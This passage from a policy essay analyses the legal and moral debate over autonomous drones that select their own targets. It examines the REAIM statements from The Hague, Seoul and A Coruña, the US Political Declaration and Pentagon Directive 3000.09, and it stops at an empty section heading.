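The accountability gap is narrower than it first appears. An officer who knows that buses use the road and that the drone often mistakes them for troop carriers has much of the knowledge that a prosecutor must prove. The ICRC says that launching a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand or predict is like firing blindly and violates the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Even if no court convicts an individual, the state remains responsible for violations by its forces. People who kill civilians by mistake with ordinary weapons often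 commit no crime either.

But autonomy will probably widen the gap. A pilot who hits a bus has usually seen it, and the video may show what was visible before impact. When a drone without a radio hits a bus, investigators have to reconstruct what several people expected weeks or months earlier. An army could also make convictions less likely by telling its officers less about how often the drones fail. A clearer rule could reduce the incentive to do this by requiring officers to know, before they launch a drone, what it can mistake for a target.

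### Letting a machine decide a death

Better software would answer many of these objections, but not the moral one. Suppose a drone attacks only enemy soldiers, recognises every surrender and never causes excessive civilian harm. If it finds a sentry and kills him, the killing may be lawful, but no person has considered whether that particular man should die.

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about such weapons in 2013. He argued that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects. In words that Human Rights Watch quotes, they become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", with nobody considering whether there is another way out. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life because it is not alive. This objection would apply even if the machine identified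 every target correctly. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, take a similar view. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports their warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they mean machines autonomously targeting humans.

Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, rejected this way of thinking in a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes. He said there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. In his view, human control is useful if it helps armies distinguish targets and protect civilians, but it should not be "an end in itself". If a perfect drone would kill only the sentry, while a human crew would also kill two farmers by mistake, requiring the human crew would mean letting the farmers die to protect the sentry's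 dignity.

Another difficulty for the dignity argument is that much of ordinary warfare also seems to violate dignity, if dignity requires someone to think about each victim. An artillery crew that shells a trench has usually never seen the soldiers in it, and nobody considers them individually. IHL also lets armies kill enemy combatants without first looking for a non-lethal alternative.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the artillery crew at least chose to fire at that trench at that moment, and can be ashamed of it afterwards. This is a real difference, though smaller than phrases like "killer robots" suggest, because someone also chose to launch the drone. The objection is most convincing when a drone replaces a person who would have seen the target. A pilot who sees the sentry lighting a cigarette is allowed to kill him but may still decide not to, and an autonomous drone removes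 that possibility.

Having a person approve every strike does not fully answer the objection either. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which mostly concerns software that suggests targets, warns that approval can become a formality when the suggestions come quickly. An operator who approves one every ten seconds has little time to consider the life at stake.

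One possible legal basis for the moral objection is the Martens clause in Additional Protocol I, which says that in cases no treaty covers, people remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience". According to the ICRC, the International Court of Justice has found that the clause is part of customary law, and a weapon inherently contrary to those principles would violate it. But somebody would have to establish what public conscience requires, and governments that see nothing wrong with autonomous targeting are unlikely to accept that the clause already forbids it.

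### Police, assassins and gangs

The laws of war apply only in armed conflict. In peacetime, human rights law and domestic law govern killing, and they are much stricter. For example, police may not kill a murderer who is asleep, though a soldier at war may usually kill a sleeping enemy soldier.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, prohibits arbitrary killing. Human Rights Watch says police may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. An autonomous drone could hardly meet this standard. It might detect a gun, but it would also have to determine whether the person was about to fire and whether talking might end the danger. Someone facing a drone may also panic and look more threatening as a result. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, said states should not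 develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless it is established that their use respects the right to life.

A government that sends a drone to assassinate an exiled opponent in peacetime cannot justify the killing by calling him a military target. It would violate his right to life and would normally be murder under the law of the country where he died. The same is true of a gang that kills a rival with a drone. Armed groups fighting in a war are different, since IHL binds them as well as states. Before the November 2026 conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless prohibited, Anews reports.

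Most of the killings in the film *Slaughterbots* would therefore already be crimes, and a new law against such killings would add little. Restrictions on making and selling the drones might do more, because they could apply before anyone was killed. But the Geneva talks have focused on armed conflict, while Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers policing. Without such a treaty or a domestic ban, a company could be free to sell police forces a drone that armies had agreed not to use.

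## What did the 2023 Hague statement say, and why did it leave these drones out?

The Hague statement, officially the "Call to Action", contains no rule about drones or any other weapon. Governments issued it on 16 February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted with South Korea. The Dutch had already decided to leave autonomous weapons to other meetings, and they wanted a text that both the United States and China would support. Governments agreed on more practical texts at later summits in Seoul and A Coruña. An army could still follow all three statements and launch drones that select their own targets.

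### What the 25 points contain

The Call consists of a short preamble and 25 numbered points. The first 16 mostly describe the situation, and seven of those begin with "We recognise". In the other nine, the signatories invite governments, companies and researchers to run training courses, write national strategies, share good practices and keep talking. The words "weapon", "autonomous", "lethal", "target", "drone" and "control" do not appear in the text that REAIM published. The Call mentions international law but doesn't name international humanitarian law.

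The Call refers instead to "AI systems" and "AI in the military domain", phrases that cover both payroll software and drones that hunt tanks. The Call covers a drone that uses AI, but every sentence that applies to the drone also applies to payroll software.

Points 6 and 12 come closest to addressing who chooses a target. In point 6, the signatories promise to work towards keeping people "responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI". In point 12, they reiterate the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight of the use of AI systems".

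Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a supply road for two hours and attack any truck that matches its target profile, and it destroys a truck that nobody has looked at. The officer signed the order and accepted responsibility for whatever the drone did, so she can claim to meet point 6. She chose the road, the time and the profile, and her commander approved the plan, so people oversaw "the use of" an AI system, which is all that point 12 mentions.

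A critic could answer that people can be accountable for a decision only if a person made it, and that nobody decided to attack this truck. That is a reasonable reading of point 6, and it resembles the Red Cross view that humans must judge the lawfulness of each attack. But the officer can reply that the launch was the decision, and the text doesn't settle who is right. The signatories also promised only to "work to" ensure accountability, so a government could keep that promise for years without achieving it.

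Point 12 ends with a reminder of "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This could be a warning that an operator who approves a target every few seconds is not really overseeing anything. An army could also cite it as an excuse for not having people check targets, since they have too little time to do so in a fast battle.

Point 13 is probably harder for the officer to meet. It says that military personnel who use AI should sufficiently understand its characteristics, including the consequences of its limitations. An officer who didn't know that her drone often mistakes buses for troop carriers would arguably fall short, but if she knew and launched it anyway, she would meet point 13, though she might be guilty of something else. Point 8 even gives armies a reason to hurry, because the signatories recognise that failing to adopt AI in time may put them at a military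 disadvantage. They also warn that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm.

The critics whom Sterling cited in the Reuters report also said the statement failed to address the risk that AI could escalate a conflict, which is only partly right. The preamble lists "the risk of unintended escalation within the spectrum of armed force" among the world's concerns about military AI, but none of the 25 points includes a proposal to reduce that risk. The closest is point 1, which acknowledges that AI may affect international security and stability.

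### Why the hosts set autonomous weapons aside

The summit grew out of a demand for rules on autonomous weapons. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces it to a 2021 motion by the Dutch parliament calling on the government to work on a treaty regulating these weapons. A briefing note by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) also links the summit to an earlier motion, and to a promise the foreign minister made in an October 2022 debate on autonomous weapons.

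By the time of that debate, the government had already chosen a broader subject for the summit. From September 2022 it was inviting organisations to run sessions there. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* acknowledged, in a note on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), "the importance of addressing the concerns around LAWS in the appropriate fora" and said the summit was about military uses of AI more broadly. The most obvious such forum was the GGE in Geneva. The government had told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that its international discussions on autonomous weapons took place there.

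Weapons in general were still on the agenda. The same invitation said that the summit would focus on "the use of force" and the steps leading to it, and gave AI in weapon systems as an example. The organisers were therefore trying to discuss weapons that use AI without discussing weapons that select their own targets. This was unlikely to work well because the attendees were interested in both.

Autonomous weapons came up repeatedly at the Hague summit, but its statement didn't mention them. According to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published by the American law and policy website Just Security, the public sessions covered drone swarms, and the Red Cross and Amnesty International presented their positions on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The most discussed topic was how people and machines should work together and what meaningful human control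 requires. DutchNews.nl reported that Amnesty was also collecting signatures against killer robots while companies demonstrated robot dogs.

The note in the invitation is good evidence that the Dutch deliberately left LAWS off the official agenda, but weaker evidence about the Call itself, which governments agreed on months later. Perhaps somebody proposed a sentence on autonomous weapons and others rejected it, or perhaps nobody proposed one.

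The idea of "responsible AI" also made the omission easier. According to Just Security, the US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for all its uses of AI in 2020, and NATO adopted its own in 2021. The summit brought this approach to a much larger group of countries. Principles meant for every use of AI tend to be about good practice, such as training, testing and oversight. A ban on a type of weapon requires governments to say that some uses are unacceptable however well an army trains and tests.

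### The same division at the United Nations

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly separated the two subjects in a similar way. Its Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), asks the Secretary-General to report on military AI and to collect governments' views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The sponsors were the Netherlands and South Korea, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS.

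The resolution came 22 months after the Hague summit, so it cannot have caused the omission there. But it shows that the hosts continued to separate the two subjects and that most governments accepted this. In the committee vote on the draft, 165 countries voted in favour, North Korea and Russia voted against, and six countries abstained, according to the United Nations record.

The resolution still has a lot to do with weapons. In its preamble, governments note that they are putting AI into weapon systems and refer to safeguards that include "human judgment and control over the use of force". They also call for the talks on military AI and the talks on LAWS to complement each other.

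Some contributors to the Secretary-General's report paid little attention to the restriction. Acheson (2025) quoted it on the first page of *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, a submission for a women's peace organisation, but argued in the first chapter that people must control the use of force and that software lacks the compassion and judgement to decide on it. This argument is about autonomous weapons, but it would be hard to write about AI and killing without making it.

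Separate talks on military AI and autonomous weapons make sense because armies also use AI for logistics, intelligence and cyber operations, which the Geneva group does not cover, and some autonomous weapons need no AI. But an AI-guided drone that selects its own targets falls under both subjects, so diplomats in one forum can refer it to the other.

A government that opposes any rule could say at a military AI summit that autonomous weapons should be discussed in Geneva, then block a rule there on its own, because decisions in Geneva require consensus. Before the Hague summit, two Dutch members of parliament, Van Dijk and Hammelburg (2022), objected in *Motie van de leden Jasper van Dijk en Hammelburg* ("Motion by members Jasper van Dijk and Hammelburg") that their government was relying mainly on a treaty body that works by consensus. They asked it to pursue a treaty banning fully autonomous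 weapons, outside that body if necessary.

### A text for both Washington and Beijing

The Dutch government also wanted support from as many countries as possible, especially the most powerful ones. In a letter on the results, ministers told the Dutch House of Representatives that more than 50 countries from different regions had joined. They highlighted the United States and China, which they called the two most important players in the field. The text came out of a year and a half of consultations with countries from every region.

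Sterling reported that the United States and other powerful countries were reluctant to accept legal limits on military AI because they feared falling behind their rivals. The Call was not legally binding, but the United States or China might still have refused to support it if it had included a sentence against drones that select their own targets. That would explain why the text is so general, but it is an inference, since no public record shows either government threatening to withhold its signature.

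Some countries may also have declined to endorse the Call because it left weapons out. Brazil, South Africa and Austria, which Just Security describes as invested in a ban on LAWS, did not endorse it, though they may have had other reasons.

Reports differ on how many countries endorsed the statement. Sterling's figure of more than 60 is the best known, but 57, the figure in Just Security, is probably more accurate. It is consistent with what Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer in April 2023, that the total was almost 60. A photo caption in Sterling's report says that representatives of more than 60 countries posed together after the summit, so the larger figure may count the people on stage. DutchNews.nl reports 60 signatories but only about 50 countries in attendance, although Just Security counted 80 at the ministers' meeting. The total could also have changed over time, because the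 Dutch government kept a running list of supporters and the signatories invite others to join in point 25.

Israel took part in the summit but did not sign the statement, and India did not sign either. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine did not attend. As a result, neither country endorsed the statement, although their war has produced most of the evidence about these drones.

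### Critics and organisers

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the technology site Gizmodo that the Call offered a "vague and incorrect vision" of military AI. SafeGround, an Australian group, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Jessica Dorsey, the law professor who had asked about enforcement, told Sterling that states could now develop military AI in any way they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'". The example of the officer and her truck-hunting drone supports Dorsey's point. The officer followed orders, accepted responsibility and planned the attack with her commander, so it would be hard to show that she acted irresponsibly by the Call's standards.

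Campaigners also worried that the summits would draw attention away from a treaty. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), Stop Killer Robots urged governments not to "get distracted" and complained that the Seoul summit doubled as an exhibition for companies that make AI weapons. It is hard to tell whether the summits delayed a treaty. The Geneva experts had been meeting since 2016 and had made little progress towards a ban by 2023, so REAIM can't be the original cause of the delay. It seems more likely that the summits gave governments an easy way to show concern, because a minister who has endorsed a statement on responsible AI can cite it when voters ask about killer robots.

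The Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the Call was compatible with their work towards a ban and clearer rules on autonomous weapons. Before the summit, Hoekstra and Ollongren, the foreign and defence ministers, had described it as a first step in setting an international agenda. Afterwards, ministers told the Tweede Kamer that a broad dialogue was essential for governments to eventually regulate the technology effectively.

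Their case for a wider agenda is strong, and some of the best evidence for it comes from their critics. Stop Killer Robots noted in 2024 that Israel had used software to suggest people to strike in Gaza, and the United States had used AI to identify military objects for attack in Iraq and Syria. A rule on autonomous weapons would not cover such software if a person approves each target. The software still needed to be discussed, and REAIM was a reasonable place to start.

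The argument that a passage on autonomous weapons would have duplicated the work in Geneva is much less convincing. The signatories could have said what a person must know or do before an AI system uses force, and left the definition of LAWS and any ban to the GGE. At the next summit, 19 months later, governments took a small step in this direction.

### Seoul, 2024

The Seoul summit produced the Blueprint for Action, a 20-point text that REAIM (2024) published in September. It names international humanitarian law and lists "AI-enabled weapons" first among the uses that deserve particular attention from policymakers. It also states that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", which would make it harder for the officer in the earlier example to blame the software.

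Point 9(e), the most relevant passage, says that appropriate human involvement needs to continue throughout the development and use of military AI, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". This wording may be a compromise between the United States, which prefers the term "judgment", and supporters of a treaty, who prefer "control". The General Assembly used almost the same phrase three months later.

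"Measures that relate to" control are not the same as control. A one-day course for army officers on when to launch drones that select their own targets would be a measure relating to human judgement. A critic could reply that no human is involved while a drone without a radio is searching for a target. That argument is stronger than any based on the Hague text, but it still depends on what a government considers "appropriate".

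Governments used firmer language for nuclear weapons. In point 5, they called it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using them. The drafters evidently knew how to ask for control directly, but they or their governments chose not to do so for conventional weapons.

Official summaries can make the Blueprint sound stronger than it is. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted the next summit, said the Blueprint's principles include "meaningful human control", the standard that most supporters of a treaty want. That phrase does not appear in the Blueprint, which uses the word "meaningful" only once, in a sentence about young people.

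The Dutch government later gave the number of signatories as 61. The United States signed, but China did not, and the organisers again did not invite Russia. Asked about the countries that had not signed, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that "we will never have the whole world on board", according to the German broadcaster DW. It is unclear whether the passage on the use of force influenced China's decision, since the Blueprint also covered nuclear weapons and many other subjects.

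### A Coruña, 2026

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its outcome, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), is more practical than the earlier texts but weaker on human control. Paragraph 12 replaces the passage about control over the use of force with a line that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". That line does not cover a drone that selects and attacks a truck by itself, because such a drone is not a decision support system.

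The next sentence of paragraph 12 is broader and could apply to the drone. It says that human involvement should be appropriate to the circumstances, including the system's function, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. This is a useful list for a commander, but it sets no minimum. A commander could consider everything on it and conclude that, under heavy jamming, it is appropriate to have no human involvement after launch.

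The AI-generated summary above *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also exaggerates when it describes the text as "emphasising human control over AI weapons". The text uses the word "control" only in a passing reference to "loss of control" and in the military expression "command and control". It mentions lethal autonomous weapons once, where governments note that the Geneva talks are under way.

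The statement's practical recommendations could still do some good. It calls for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and for testing each system for particular uses. It also says armies should maintain audit trails and consider digital forensics and clear procedures for investigating incidents. If an army recorded which targets an operator had approved and which the software had selected alone, investigators would no longer have to infer this from wreckage. But the statement does not require armies to show these records to outsiders.

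The Hague signatories only mentioned escalation, but the A Coruña text also suggests that governments consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, to reduce the risk that a misunderstanding leads to war.

On the day, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text. RSIS counted 40 by late February, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 by July. Ukraine and Austria are on it, although neither had endorsed the Hague statement. The United States, China and Russia are not. (The Straits Times suggests that China had stayed out of both earlier texts, but it endorsed the first.)

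| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries endorsing | 57 | 61 | 45 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Names AI-enabled weapons | No | Yes | Only in connection with legal reviews |
| Names international humanitarian law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human control over the use of force | Not mentioned | "Measures that relate to" it | Not mentioned |

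The A Coruña text contains less than the Blueprint on human control over the use of force, yet fewer countries endorsed it. The softer language was evidently not enough to keep the United States' endorsement or regain China's. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Brekelmans called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

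The summit ended without an announcement of a fourth. RSIS thinks another summit would need to focus on putting limits into practice rather than producing another document. During the summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had said that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough and called for laws. Separate UN talks on military AI continued with a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026.

### The three texts and the Zaporizhzhia strike

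Russia endorsed none of the three texts, so it broke no promise under them when its drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Even if it had endorsed them all, none would have prohibited the launch on the grounds that software, not a person, would select what to hit. According to the Ukrainian account, operators sent the drone to a petrol station, and its software was searching for propane tanks to attack. If that account is right and Russia had endorsed the texts, a Russian commander could say under the Hague text that his officers were accountable for the launch and had overseen the choice of the station. He would have more difficulty under the Seoul text, because the drone had no antenna and nobody could exercise judgement or control once it was flying, but he could still call the choice of the station an "appropriate" measure. The A Coruña sentence on human judgement would not apply.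 The paragraphs on testing, legal review and records would be more useful, because investigators could ask whether Russia had tested the drone among apartment buildings and who had approved its use in a city. The signatories of all three texts also affirm their obligations under international law, but that law already bound Russia.

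## What do the US declaration and Pentagon rules require of a human?

Neither the US declaration on military AI nor the Pentagon's rules require a person to approve the target of an autonomous drone. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US State Department unveiled at the Hague summit in February 2023 and revised that November, mentions both weapons and autonomy, unlike the Call to Action from the same summit. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 goes further by requiring senior officials to review most drones that select their own targets before the armed forces can develop or field them. Both texts are about the people who build, test, buy and launch weapons, and an army can follow them without anyone looking at the target.

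### Five paragraphs and a truck-hunting drone

The final, non-binding declaration has ten paragraphs, A to J, listing measures the endorsing states think they "should" implement. It describes an autonomous system as one "operating without further human intervention after activation", which fits a drone that selects its own targets.

The fullest guide to the declaration is a commentary by Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who worked on it, and Chris Jenks, a US Army legal adviser who did not. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that "military AI capabilities" includes payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons. Most of the declaration's paragraphs therefore have to apply to both, but paragraphs C and E mention weapon systems.

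Five of the paragraphs matter most for the drone in the earlier example, which an officer sends to hunt trucks on a supply road for two hours.

**Senior oversight (C).** Senior officials should oversee the "development and deployment" of AI whose use could have serious consequences, including AI in weapons. Steene and Jenks point out that this wording does not cover use. A general could satisfy paragraph C by reviewing the drone before the army develops it and again before units receive it, and no senior official would have to know about the two-hour search.

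**Appropriate care (E).** Under paragraph E, which does cover use, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care". According to Steene and Jenks, this includes obeying the laws of war. The officer must already obey those laws, and paragraph E contains no example of care beyond that.

**Training (G).** People who use AI, or approve its use, should understand it well enough to make "context-informed judgments on the use of those systems". The officer has to judge whether to use the drone, but not which truck it hits. Training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. This bias is mostly a danger when a person approves a machine's suggestions, and the truck-hunting drone makes none. The officer could still trust the drone too much before launch, for instance by relying on an error rate that engineers measured on an empty test range.

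**Testing (I).** States should rigorously test AI systems "within their well-defined uses" and throughout their lives. If the army tested the drone only on military trucks in open country, using it on a road with buses would arguably break this promise. For software that keeps learning or updating, states should also check that critical safety features still work. Paragraph I is probably the most useful one for civilians near the road, but a drone that selects its own targets can still pass every test.

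**Deactivation (J).** States should have safeguards against failure, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. Deactivation is only an example, so the paragraph doesn't require an off switch in human hands. Steene and Jenks illustrate it with self-destruct systems on space rockets, which monitor the rocket and react faster than a person could. A drone without a radio might similarly meet paragraph J with a timer that destroys it after two hours. The timer wouldn't stop the drone from attacking a truck full of farm workers that matched its target profile in the first ten minutes.

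None of the five paragraphs requires a human to approve a target. The closest thing to a general rule on human control is in the introduction, where the endorsing states say that the use of military AI should be accountable within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The officer who ordered the launch belongs to such a chain.

### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version contained twelve sets of best practices, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. The November version had ten paragraphs and no longer included a sentence about keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The final text also lacks the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon's standard for autonomous weapons, which seems to have been dropped from the paragraph on appropriate care.

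Steene and Jenks comment on the final text paragraph by paragraph but give no reason for either change. The United States had probably not changed its mind about nuclear weapons, since it endorsed a similar sentence in Seoul ten months later. The drafters may have wanted more signatures, and some governments may have found the shorter text easier to accept. At the end of October 2023 no country had publicly endorsed the February version, and on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 had endorsed the declaration. The timing alone does not prove that the changes persuaded them.

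### The critics and a drafter's defence

The February version already disappointed campaigners. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, criticized it more mildly. Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the group, called the principles commendable but said that any state could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". His colleague Shannon Bugos traced the declaration to the Geneva talks, where many states wanted a binding ban and the United States was resisting one.

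Steene and Jenks call the declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step". They expected the endorsing states to meet from early 2024 to share what they had learned, and stressed that the laws of war bind every state anyway. The declaration also covers software that suggests targets to people, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out. No court enforces the declaration, but it will still have done some good if it leads an army to test such software properly.

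Klare is right that nobody can enforce the declaration, and it would often be hard even to establish that a state had broken it. All five paragraphs above contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides what is appropriate for its own forces. Under paragraph F, a state's defence personnel should be able to audit how engineers developed the software. Steene and Jenks say this does not extend to people outside the state's defence establishment. The endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, so outsiders depend on what each government chooses to publish.

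### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense can enforce Directive 3000.09 on its own forces. It issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. At the time, an official described the new edition to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, as "a clarification, not a major change". Both editions define an autonomous weapon in almost the same words.

The main standard is a promise, in the Department of Defense's January 2023 summary, to design these weapons so that the people in charge of them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. The officer who chose the road, the two hours and the target profile has made all those decisions.

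The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. A commander could use the rules of engagement to require a person to approve every truck as a target, but the directive contains no such instruction.

Critics have complained about the word "appropriate" since 2012. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic and the Arms Control Association both point out that the 2023 edition still does not explain it. The vague wording has a practical purpose, which is to let the required level of judgment vary by weapon. A level that is sensible for a gun that must stop a missile in seconds would be far too low for a drone that hunts trucks for two hours. But the department could have set different levels for different weapons.

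The directive's strictest requirement is that senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, the weapon must have been shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions. Several types of weapon are exempt, mainly defensive ones. DefenseScoop (2023) lists supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, and remotely deployed drones, as well as weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.

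| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets its operator has selected | Not required |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a base | Not required |
| Supervised weapon that protects a deployed drone from enemy equipment | Not required |
| Autonomous jammer used against enemy equipment | Not required |
| Drone that finds and attacks trucks, with or without supervision | Required, unless waived |
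| Drone that finds and attacks people, with or without supervision | Required, unless waived |

Supervision alone does not exempt the truck-hunting drone, because its purpose is to attack. This rule is a real safeguard, more specific than anything in the Call to Action or the declaration.

The safeguard also has gaps. Breaking Defense reports that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters the directive does not cover science and technology work. A laboratory could therefore build and fly an experimental drone before any senior review. The Harvard clinic says there is little transparency about the waivers for urgent military need. Such a need would be easiest to claim during a war in which the enemy is jamming radio links, which is also when an army most wants autonomous drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) says the United States would lose exclusive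 control over any autonomous weapons that left the country.

### Why people think it requires a human in the loop

The Pentagon does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the research institute CSIS before the directive's 2023 edition, explained that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained that requirement, and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The new edition did not change this. Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

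The phrase "human judgment over the use of force" is easy to misread as requiring a person to judge each use of force, and outsiders can mistake a review that CSIS calls "incredibly rigorous" for a ban.

Pentagon officials sometimes add to the confusion. In June 2026 one told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The directive doesn't require this, though it may be a fair description of how the department uses AI. Bloomberg's report, which NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also revealed that the Pentagon had quietly approved a new targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that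 the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The same doctrine includes warnings about relying on AI without human oversight and about "serious moral and legal dilemmas". So the Pentagon has not decided to remove people from every strike. But Directive 3000.09 would not stop it from doing so for some strikes, as long as the weapons pass the review or get a waiver.

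### The rules in late 2026

President Donald Trump ordered a new edition of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defense secretary) 90 days to update it, until 3 September, and required him to review it every year. In late July, Tan (2026) was still discussing a future update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. By early December there was no public sign of a new edition. The 2023 text therefore still seems to be in force, though the department could have revised it quietly, as it did the targeting doctrine.

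Trump's memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update might contain. The department is to adopt AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum's only mention of human oversight is a complaint that competitors show little regard for it. But it also calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. A drone without a radio link would have difficulty meeting this definition if the new directive applied it strictly to each flight, but could meet it easily if a timer counted as corrective action.

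Experts also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan wants to update the existing definitions without overhauling them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Under this broader definition, a program that picks trucks for human pilots to strike might need a senior review, although today's directive would treat the pilots' drones as semi-autonomous.

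The declaration's status is less certain. It has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, so the endorsements technically still stand. But Trump does not mention it in his memorandum, and his government declined to endorse the A Coruña text in February 2026. It also opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The US government seems to have lost interest in the declaration without formally abandoning it.

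Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow principles like those in the declaration. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and other tools. Officials on four projects said that the requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines was allowed ten employees but had three in February.

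The sample was only ten projects, some at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines. But the declaration depends on this kind of work, and if the country that wrote it has only three of the ten people it planned for, other endorsing states may not be doing much better.

### A new command for drones

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to buy and use far more drones. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems who would report directly to senior leaders (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On 30 September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. According to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technological change.

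The team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command has a year to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating at a basic level by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law from Congress, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for it in the annual defence bill is doubtful. According to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

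The command is responsible for cheap drones and robots in general, many of which will have pilots, so the word "autonomous" in its name is little guide to who will choose targets. Budget totals are no better a guide. Trump's $1.5 trillion defence request for fiscal year 2027 includes aircraft, salaries and everything else, and even spending on drones alone would not show how many can select their own targets.

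The command could still put pressure on the review process. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. Manufacturers of cheap drones change their software often, and a slow review adds proportionally more to the cost of a $500 drone than to that of a warship. Officials will probably want faster reviews or more exemptions. Faster reviews could be reasonable for minor changes, but less so for a retrained vision model.

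### The dispute with Anthropic

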